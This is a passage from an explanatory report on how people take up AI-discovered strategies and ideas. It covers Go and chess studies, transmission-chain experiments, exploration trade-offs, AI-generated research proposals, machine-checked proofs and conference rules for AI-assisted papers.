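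Younger players gained more, perhaps because they were more willing to use the programs or better at using them. Their winning rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Players at every skill level improved, the weakest slightly more than the best. Players in China and South Korea, where AlphaGo had attracted far more interest, improved more than players in Japan.

### What before-and-after evidence can't show

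Nobody randomly assigned professionals to study with a program, and neither research team knew who had used one. Better coaching, more online practice or something else could have improved their play at the same time. The sudden jump after decades of little change and the growing match between players' moves and the program's make this less likely. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than top professionals, so having one more opponent to practise against doesn't seem to explain the later improvement.

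Comparing young players with older ones measures the programs' effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They changed at similar rates before 2017, which supports that assumption. Choi and colleagues argue that the difference between the groups understates the full effect, because older players used the programs too.

Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players couldn't get them until 1989, so researchers can compare players with and without access in the same years. Go doesn't allow this comparison, because strong Go programs were free and reached everyone at nearly the same time. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared the two groups of chess players and found that the computers helped people improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. Those computers were weaker than the best players,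 and the benefits went to players less skilled than the computers.

Both Go studies also used an AI program to judge how well people played. If programs of this type misjudge the same moves, a player who copies those mistakes will seem to improve. The younger players' better results against older opponents are reassuring, because the winner of a game doesn't depend on a program's evaluation. However, these results show only that younger players improved relative to older ones.

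### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves why a program chose a move. Schut and colleagues instead looked inside a program for ideas that people didn't have yet, and tried to teach those ideas to people. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero had searched several lines of play and selected one. The program represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that were consistently stronger along the selected line than along the rejected ones. They treated each such pattern as a "concept", a unit of knowledge that motivates a plan.

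Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. The earlier version studied some of these positions with their solutions, then faced new ones. This step, including the search for a suitable earlier version, removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then kept only those that were easier to describe using patterns from AlphaZero's games than using patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

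Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
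|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

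The experiment shows that such ideas aren't necessarily too hard for people to learn. But no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so we can't tell how much the grandmasters learned about any particular concept. Schut and colleagues note that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the first may have taught the players to look for odd moves in general, though they doubt that players at this level need reminding to look for hidden ideas. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The experiment ended with the second set of puzzles, so we don't know whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or used them in their own games.

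### A machine strategy that people dropped

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who sees an AI's strategy and then track how it passes from person to person. Brinkmann and colleagues did this in 2022 with transmission chains, in which each player sees the previous player's solution before giving their own.

Players saw a network of six points joined by arrows. Following each arrow added 20 or 140 points to their score or took away 20 or 100. They had 15 seconds to choose a route of eight moves that earned as much as possible. People playing this sort of game tend to stop considering a route once they see a large loss on it, even if it leads to bigger gains. Brinkmann and colleagues picked some networks in which this habit hurts and others in which it helps.

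The researchers made two chains of eight players for each of 800 networks. One chain contained only people, while in the other the second player was an algorithm. The researchers had designed the algorithm to readily explore routes with early losses, unlike people. In total, 177 people took part, each playing many networks. They did not know whether the solution they saw came from a person or a machine.

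In networks where people's usual habit lowers their scores, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same position in a human-only chain. A human-only chain took eight generations to improve by roughly that much. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which could be due to chance, and people further down the chain had no advantage.

Players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from people's solutions with the same score. They couldn't tell which solutions came from the algorithm, so they weren't rejecting it for being an algorithm. They also copied less from other people's solutions that contained large losses. A move that loses 100 points looks like a mistake to someone who doesn't see what it leads to, so each new player was tempted to "correct" it.

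People also had only a modest reason to follow the algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues had tuned it to score about as well as a typical person, because they wanted to study the effect of a different habit, not of superhuman skill. And each player saw only one predecessor, so once someone dropped the unusual route, the next person had to discover it on their own.

### Choosing whom to learn from

Anything difficult is easily lost when it passes along a chain of single learners. If each learner has a 60% chance of picking up a strategy, the chance that it survives five handovers is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If each generation instead has eight learners, and all of them can study someone who uses the strategy, the chance that at least one learns it is above 99.9%, and the chance that it survives five handovers is above 99%. This works only if the next generation can tell who has the better strategy.

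Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested the value of that choice without any AI in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). They asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible. Participants passed their methods on across 12 generations. In half of the populations where people learned from one another, participants could see how well earlier players had done before choosing whom to learn from, and in the other half they couldn't.

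Two methods became common. One uses the same 15 comparisons every time, so it is easy to describe and copy. The other is more efficient and sometimes needs only five, but each step depends on the result of the one before. The simple method came to dominate 9 of the 10 populations in which people couldn't see others' scores, while the efficient one came to dominate 8 of the 10 in which they could.

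Of the people who studied a high scorer, 65% did not become high scorers themselves. The harder method still survived because the next generation could seek out those who had succeeded. In a follow-up, Thompson and colleagues found that people learned complex methods mainly by watching demonstrations, and that written descriptions added less.

*AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a follow-up that the same team planned after the 2022 chain experiment. It would replace the chains of single players with chains of groups, to test whether people also keep an AI's unusual solution when they can choose whom to learn from.

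### A machine strategy that people kept

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Later generations were all human.

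The networks were larger this time, with 12 points, and players had to make ten moves. They could see only the links leading out of the point they were on. The obvious strategy was to take the best link available, which could earn 200 points a move and 2,000 in total. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which led to a part of the network where each move earned 400. Someone who did this straight away would end up with

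7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points

The machines learned the better strategy by trying 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation tried six in the same time. None of the 195 people in that generation found the strategy, and only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations did.

From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which. For each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. They then solved four new networks by themselves, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. No player saw the same network in more than one stage, so memorising a route from an earlier stage did not help.

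About 87% of participants chose to learn from the model with the highest score. In the generation that could learn directly from the machines, 90% chose a machine. Of the 15 populations that started with machines, 9 kept the better strategy in every later generation, and the other 6 learned it but later lost it. Of the 15 human-only populations, 14 never found it.

People who could learn directly from a machine scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations, but this advantage had shrunk to about 229 points three generations later. Brinkmann and colleagues also classified populations by their top performers, so a population could count as having kept the strategy while many of its members still used the obvious one.

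### Hard to find, learnable and clearly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems in a lasting way if it meets three conditions:

- People would be unlikely to find the strategy unaided. Otherwise the machine adds little, since they would have got there anyway.
- People can learn the strategy and pass it on.
- People can recognise that the strategy is better, so that they choose to learn it from those who use it.

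The conditions can conflict, since a strategy that is hard to find is often hard to learn. In pilot experiments, some strategies were so simple that people found them without help, while others required such long and exact sequences of moves that nobody could pass them on. The researchers had to adjust the game until its strategies fell between these extremes.

In the main experiment, all the populations played a game that met the conditions, and only the presence of machines varied, so the conditions weren't tested one at a time. Evidence that each condition matters comes mostly from the pilots and from computer simulations, in which strategies failed to last if they were hard to pass on or if noisy scores hid their benefits. In an earlier version of the simulation, which appears in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann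 and colleagues, 2025), adding machines made no lasting difference when simulated learners chose at random whom to learn from.

The 2026 experiment differed from the 2022 one in several ways besides letting people choose whom to learn from, so that choice may not explain why people kept the strategy.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom learners saw | One previous player | Five players with their scores, from whom they chose one |
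| How good the machine was | About as good as a typical person | Much better than nearly everyone |
| What they could pass on | A route through one network | A rule that worked in new networks |
| How they learned | Watched one solution for 15 seconds | Watched, repeated and practised on four networks |
| What happened | The gain disappeared after one or two people | The strategy lasted in 9 of 15 populations |

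Any of these differences could have helped. Thompson and colleagues' experiment makes it likely that choice played a part, because they varied it while keeping the task the same. To measure the effect of choice on an AI's strategy, researchers would need to repeat the 2026 experiment and hide scores from half of the participants.

Outside the laboratory, the condition most likely to be missing may be a clear advantage. In the 2026 game, someone with the better strategy could earn 650 points more on a single network. Suppose a new sales method succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%. A colleague who watched 20 attempts with each would see the new method come out ahead only about 56% of the time. They could easily drop a real improvement, or adopt a useless method after a lucky run. Go players don't need to wait for enough games to average out luck, because a program can estimate the value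 of every move.

People can also fail to learn what an AI has discovered. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. They think it hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Scientists therefore still depend on the system for each new protein, while Go professionals can use what they learned from a program without having it with them.

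### Copying a move or learning a rule

Someone who copies a surprising move without knowing what it is for can use it only in the same situation, and may drop it as soon as it looks like a mistake. In the 2022 chains, players had only a set of moves to copy, and the ones that led to losses seemed easy to improve on. In 2026, players who understood that early losses lead to large gains could apply the idea to a network they had never seen, and had a reason to accept the losses.

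Brinkmann and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategy in writing. In the populations that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody did in the human-only populations, apart from the one that found the strategy by itself. The other people in the populations that began with machines may have used the obvious strategy, or followed the better one without being able to put it into words. Those who followed it without being able to describe it could still have helped to preserve it, since the next generation learned from people's moves and never read their descriptions.

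This is a higher standard than people met in di Prisco and Dello Russo's number puzzle, where most of those who accepted the AI's unexpected answer couldn't explain it. Those participants saw one suggestion for one puzzle and never found out whether the rule behind it worked elsewhere. The players in the 2026 experiment practised on four networks and saw after each how their score compared with their model's. People who can test a strange idea several times can keep it because it works, even if they don't fully understand it at first.

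Thomas Eisenmann, one of the researchers, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries could help people develop and preserve new skills instead of making them more dependent, if people can understand the discoveries. The experiment supports this for a rule that fits in one sentence and takes minutes to learn. Even so, 6 of the 15 populations lost the rule within four generations, though each person took part for only about 14 minutes.

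The Go studies can't show whether professionals would keep their new strategies for as long without access to the programs. Because the programs are still available, a player who forgets an idea can look it up again before the next match, and a young player can learn it without ever meeting someone who uses it. Professionals clearly remember enough to play better while the program is switched off, but we don't know whether they could teach the next generation to do the same if the programs disappeared. Only the laboratory experiments have tested anything like this.

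## When a novel suggestion is worth trying, and how people judge novel ideas

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot how to earn more from lunch, and it suggests replacing the menu with a single dish that changes every day. If she tries this, she gives up income she could have counted on, but she will never find a better menu without trying ideas like it. Economists and computer scientists describe this as a choice between exploring (trying options of uncertain value) and exploiting (sticking with the best option found so far).

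### A trial that pays from the fourth week

Suppose the owner's usual menu earns 0.6 a week, in arbitrary units. The novel menu has a 0.3 probability of suiting her customers. It would earn 0.9 a week if it suits them and 0.2 if it doesn't. Trying it for one week is enough to find out whether they like it.

If she had only one week left before selling the café, she should ignore the suggestion, because the novel menu would earn 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 on average. With more time, she can keep the new menu if it works and go back to the old one if it doesn't. Each week after the trial then earns 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 on average, so over n weeks the two plans earn

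trying it once: 0.41 + 0.69 × (n − 1)

never trying it: 0.6 × n

| Weeks | Never trying it | Trying it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.62 |

The trial loses 0.19 on average but adds an average of 0.09 to each later week, so it gains more than it loses if there are at least three later weeks. It still fails seven times out of ten. Over four weeks, an owner who tries the menu ends up with 2.0 if it fails and 3.6 if it works, compared with 2.4 if she never tries it. If she judges the decision by its outcome, she will usually think it was a mistake.

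A person also needs some stability, because exploring is profitable in this example only if the owner stops. If she tried a different novel menu every week, each with the same odds, she would earn 0.41 a week on average, less than if she had never tried anything.

The hardest number to estimate is the 0.3 chance of success. As in the source model, it depends on how plausible the idea seemed beforehand and on how good the chatbot's suggestions usually are. She doesn't need to know it precisely, though, because with ten weeks ahead, the trial is worthwhile if the chance is above about 12%.

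### What the example leaves out

The café owner can always go back to her old menu, but some trials do irreversible damage, and a small chance of this can outweigh the gain. Over ten weeks, the trial is worth 0.62 more than not trying. A 5% chance that it also causes a permanent loss of 12.4, or about 21 weeks of ordinary income, would cancel that advantage. This calculation understates the harm if the loss would close the café, because she couldn't make up for it with later successes. The risk may also fall on someone other than the person who decides to run the trial. A doctor who tries an AI's unusual treatment may learn something that helps later patients, but the first patient takes the risk without benefiting from that knowledge.

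The example also assumes that one week is enough to find out. If she needed five weeks, the trial would be worthwhile only over 16 weeks or more, because she loses 0.19 on average in each week of waiting. Feedback on many decisions is slower and noisier. A manager who follows an AI's advice about whom to hire may wait a year to see how the person does, and will never see how the rejected candidate would have done.

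Finally, considering a suggestion takes the owner effort even if she rejects it, and a change of plan disrupts everyone who relied on the old one. Subtracting 0.5 for retraining the cook would mean the trial needed nine weeks to break even instead of four. Effort and disruption matter more with a chatbot than with a human adviser, because a chatbot can produce another plausible alternative to a settled decision in seconds. The owner could have predicted that it would supply one if asked, so she has little reason to reopen the decision just because an alternative exists.

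### Following an algorithm that explores

People differ in how much they like to explore, so an AI system might be more persuasive if it explored about as much as they do. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) tested this with an online game in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo. Players made 70 choices among ten boxes. Each box gave a random number of points around its own fixed average, and players could learn about a box only by opening it.

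Everyone first played alone, which showed how much they explored by themselves. Most then played again with an algorithm that recommended a box before every choice, while a control group carried on without advice. The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score:

score = expected points + φ × uncertainty about the box's average

The number φ sets how attractive the unknown is. Suppose one box has averaged about 60 points over nine openings, and another has never been opened but players should expect it to yield 50. The uncertainty is about 3.2 for the first box and 10 for the second. With φ at 0.4, the familiar box scores 61 and the unopened one 54. With φ at 3.3, the familiar box scores 70 and the unopened one 83. The researchers used these two values and a balanced one, 1.4, which gives the two boxes almost equal scores. In simulations, all three versions averaged 61 or 62 points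 per choice when they played alone.

The analysis covers 587 people. Players rated the advice afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined how useful they found it and how much they relied on it.

| Advice | Switches between boxes per game | Average points | Rating of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 58.9 | – |
| Exploitative | 14.6 | 60.4 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.65 |
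| Explorative | 26.0 | 60.0 | 0.45 |

Players' choices matched the explorative algorithm's recommendations about 39% less often than they matched the exploitative algorithm's. This exaggerates the difference in influence, because an exploitative algorithm mostly recommends the box with the best rewards so far, which many players would have opened anyway. Bao and colleagues used each player's choices from the first half to predict what they would do without advice, then estimated how much the recommendations influenced their choices. By this measure, players still gave more weight to the exploitative algorithm.

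Players were most influenced by an algorithm that explored less than they did. They weren't more willing to follow an algorithm because it explored as much as they did. Players who explored a lot on their own followed the advice most and gained the most from it. Those who rarely explored were reluctant to follow an algorithm that recommended exploring.

Bao and colleagues suggest that players took consistent advice as a sign of expertise and thought that an algorithm that kept changing its recommendation was guessing. They didn't test this explanation directly, but if they're right, the game's design would have deepened players' distrust. When a player ignored a recommendation to open an unfamiliar box, the box stayed unfamiliar, so the algorithm kept recommending exploration. As a result, the players who most distrusted its advice saw the most erratic recommendations.

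The reluctance did little harm here, since average points didn't differ reliably between the three kinds of advice. It would do more harm in a task where the best option is hard to find without a long search. The game showed players the result of each choice immediately and carried no risk of disaster, so it favoured exploration about as much as any real decision could.

### Is there a bias against novel ideas?

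In the box game, every option was on the screen, but when people judge a new idea, they also have to imagine what it would lead to. Research from before chatbots suggests that people often rate ideas lower for being novel.

In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo made some participants feel uncertain by telling them they might win extra payment in a lottery. These participants still said they valued creative ideas, but a test of how quickly they paired words with good or bad associations showed that they favoured practicality over creativity. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted some participants to be less tolerant of uncertainty, and these participants rated an inventive running shoe design as less creative than other participants did. People may therefore reject a novel idea even when they sincerely believe they want one.

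In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found a similar pattern among experts. They had 142 researchers score 150 medical research proposals, and measured each proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

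A low score for a novel proposal may be correct. In the café example, the owner is right to expect less from the new menu in its first week. The evidence for a bias would be stronger if rejected novel proposals later did better than accepted familiar ones, but researchers rarely see what a rejected proposal would have produced.

### AI research ideas that looked more novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that experts scored AI ideas higher for novelty than human ones. In their study, 49 researchers who study language models had ten days to write one proposal each, and an AI system wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers couldn't tell who had written what, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10.

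Reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average score of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 compared with 6.61), but chance could explain that difference. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty and excitement, but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility.

These reviewers seem to have liked novelty, unlike those in the medical study. One possible reason is that Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting unusual keyword pairs, while Si and colleagues asked reviewers for their opinion. Reviewers may call an idea novel because it excites them. The proposals were also for small projects that a researcher could finish in three months, so little would have been lost if one failed.

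The experiment compared the AI's top-ranked ideas with human ideas that generally weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 human writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, cut them to about 200 by discarding repeats, and submitted only those it ranked highest. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) also describes the experiment as a comparison of two ways of producing and selecting ideas.

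### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how good the ideas were by having people carry them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 experienced researchers one idea from the first study. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and the code.

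| Average score (1–10) | Human idea, as a proposal | Human idea, carried out | AI idea, as a proposal | AI idea, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas. The AI's ideas ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's early advantage disappeared, but doesn't establish that its ideas were worse.

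The fall in novelty scores is the oddest result, because testing an idea can't make it less new. The first reviewers' scores must have reflected something besides novelty, or the second reviewers must have given lower novelty scores when the results disappointed them. Either way, a person who judges a proposal to be new may partly be reacting to how promising it sounds.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons with older methods and high computing costs. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced planned human ratings with automatic ones to save money, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion. People who carried out human ideas spent about 19 hours longer on average than those who carried out AI ideas, which may have helped the human projects a little.

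The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and were all about ways to write prompts. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about the ideas of the models people use now. The reviewers' difficulty is more likely to persist, because it comes from judging an idea before anyone has tried it.

### Picking the best of 200

Anyone who picks the most promising of many ideas should expect some disappointment. Suppose a judge scores 200 ideas, and each score is the idea's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. The idea with the top score is probably good, but its error is probably also in its favor. About half of its lead over the average idea is luck, and that half disappears when someone carries out the idea. A researcher who submits their only idea hasn't chosen it for its high score, so there is no reason to expect a similar drop.

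This would explain part of the gap in Si and colleagues' experiment only if the AI ranker and the human reviewers tended to make the same errors, such as overrating ideas with impressive names. The experiment doesn't settle whether they did, but it does show how large the errors were. When the researchers split the first study's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to predict which ideas the other group had put in the top or bottom quarter, the predictions were right only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The best AI judge was right 53.3% of the time.

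Selection can still be worthwhile. In the example with 200 ideas, the winner is far better than a typical idea even without the luck that raised its score. The mistake is to take that score at face value when deciding how much to spend on the idea.

Research suggests that AI judges overrate ideas that sound new. The review *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes two tests in which models were consistently too optimistic when judging research ideas. *HindSight* (2026) compared ideas generated by language models with papers published later. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29.

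We should partly expect that correlation from a good judge, because other researchers weren't about to have an original idea themselves, so it is less likely to turn up in their next papers. An idea that was ahead of its time gets a low score on this test, as does one that was merely strange. Carrying ideas out, as Si and colleagues did, is a fairer test but takes about 100 hours per idea.

### When a computer can check the argument

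In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a proof. With a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program checks whether each step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the argument looks natural to a mathematician.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by one of its internal models. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which theoretical computer scientists had been trying to settle for over two decades. The conjecture states that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method could do it for large systems.

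The proof came with a Lean certificate, but hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs when the computer scientist Aaronson wrote about the release a day later in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without an AI system's help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could be used despite known obstacles, and it relied on a construction she called "alien craziness".

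Without the certificate, an expert could reasonably have set such a paper aside. In the source model, a wrong argument has almost no chance of passing the check, so a proof that passes should convince readers even if they thought the claim very unlikely and have little trust in the AI. Moshkovitz could therefore assume that her confusion came from a gap in her own understanding. By the end of October, she had studied the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra and was giving talks that explained the construction in terms specialists already knew.

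A year earlier, experts could still correct AI systems themselves. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's account of a research problem on which GPT-5's first suggestion was wrong. Aaronson explained how he knew, and after a few rounds GPT-5 produced something useful.

It is also worth exploring more when ideas are easy to check. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems. Roughly nine in ten attempts failed, which wasted computing time but did no other harm. A café owner or a hospital couldn't tolerate that rate of failure.

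Even with a proof checker, people still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the program verifies a different theorem from the one they meant. For example, if a definition describes objects that can't exist, almost any statement about those objects is trivially true. Some of OpenAI's results also came without a certificate, and one, on the Hodge conjecture, contained a sign error.

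### A physics design that looked wrong

A proof checker alone can't show that a physics experiment will work, because the equipment and the world may not behave as the calculation assumes. In *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025), the journalist Anil Ananthaswamy describes how the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues used the program PyTheus to design quantum experiments. One task was to entangle two photons that had never met, so that measurements on them would be linked more strongly than classical physics allows.

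The standard method, from the 1990s, starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each. PyTheus produced a simpler design that used neither entangled pairs at the start nor a joint measurement, and instead arranged the light sources so that nobody could tell which had produced the photons. The researchers at first thought the design must be wrong, but their analysis showed that it should work. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing built a version and reported in 2024 that it worked.

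Their doubt was sensible, because building the experiment was expensive and a calculation beforehand cost little. They had to understand the design before they tried it, whereas with the Unique Games proof, Lean could confirm the result before any expert knew why it was true.

### If the proof is correct, what is left to decide?

One decision is whether to spend time understanding a result that everyone already accepts. Aaronson argues that mathematicians who understand the ideas in these papers could apply those ideas elsewhere, unless people are content to leave that to AI models too. OpenAI published its proofs as they were, which set off a race to explain them. Aaronson notes that this approach can leave people with thankless work. When an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two classic computing problems, the company instead paid two specialists, Virginia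 Williams and Josh Alman, to write a readable account before the announcement. Aaronson notes that this lets a company choose who presents the result.

Mathematicians have also organised some of this work themselves. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that in October Terence Tao announced a shared online project to revise OpenAI's papers. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, cite Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Careers and prizes came to depend on proofs because proofs were hard to produce, and Brune and van Erven argue that explaining results should now count for more.

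Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes "a complicated mix of feelings" after OpenAI's model solved a problem that Yuen had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, reports a similar mood of fascination and unease. Braverman objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and argues that they should decide for themselves what they want to happen.

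Conferences have to decide now how to handle papers written with AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference, where other researchers come to learn. The committee also feared getting too many papers. The previous two conferences had received about 800 each, and it expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC received 1,665, according to the public list.

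Under the new rules, nobody can be an author on more than five submissions, and authors must give their names and make their papers public. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video tests understanding separately from correctness, but the rules differ on how much it counts. According to the explanation of the policies, reviewers mainly evaluate the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, welcomes the extra effort the video demands but warns that it could hurt non-native English speakers. A correct and original proof could be rejected because its author explains it badly, which would be a new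 kind of bias against good ideas.

Authors must also disclose substantial use of AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what anyone should do with this information if it won't affect whether a paper is accepted. It might help someone who later wants to know what the author contributed. But Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word their disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once departments use them to judge candidates. Disclosures would then be less honest in the cases where they are most useful.

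Hiring committees face the harder problem, because they have to predict what a person will do. A list of proved theorems used to be good evidence of ability, since weak mathematicians could seldom prove hard ones. Fortnow points out that such a list may now partly reflect skill at prompting or access to expensive models. Recommendation letters are also less helpful than they were, because many seem to be AI-generated.

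Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of each candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands the works, for instance in a blackboard talk. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) similarly proposes giving more weight to talks, discussion and oral examination.

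These tests would catch someone who submitted an AI's proof without reading it. They less reliably distinguish someone who had an idea from someone who studied an AI's idea until they could explain it well. Whether that matters depends on the job. A department that wants someone to make sense of hundreds of unread proofs might prefer the second candidate. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges committees to say in this year's job listings which kinds of work they will reward, so that young mathematicians know what to learn.

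## Procedures and wording that change how people respond

People can decide when to look at an AI's answer, and developers can choose how to word it. Researchers have tested several such changes, usually to stop people from following wrong answers. A fair comparison also has to count how often people reject right answers, because a warning that made people reject everything an AI told them would end overreliance but also make them miss every right answer they didn't already have. Earlier sections covered explanations, which often made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and a less human-like presentation, which reduced over-adoption.

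### Answering before seeing the advice

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who made their own estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and earned a small bonus if they came within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. The researchers told participants that the advice came from another participant, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

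People who saw the advice first had less confidence in it, and fewer of their estimates were close to it. They started from the advised age and then adjusted away from it. For example, if the advice is 40 and the true age is 41, someone who starts at 40 and notices a few wrinkles might answer 45 and miss the bonus. Someone who first guessed 46 and then saw 40 might settle on 43.

In another experiment, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was bad, such as an estimate of 60 for a man of 40. Participants who saw bad advice before answering stayed too close to it. Those who answered before seeing the advice were therefore more accurate, whether the advice was good or bad, though either order was better than no advice.

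Asking people to answer before they see advice may work less well when the advice is surprising. People who had answered first tended to ignore advice that was far from their own guess. This protects them from wildly wrong advice but also makes them miss correct answers they would not have thought of. The participants were guessing ages, which takes seconds, and the advice supposedly came from a person, so the finding may not carry over to AI advice on slower decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own did at least as well as those who saw it afterwards.

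Thinking about a decision before asking for advice can also bias the advice. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice, and that this can sway the adviser. Their work concerns human advisers, but Everett and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when doctors pasted their answers into the chat. Users could avoid this by writing down their answer but leaving it out of the question.

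### Making people stop and think

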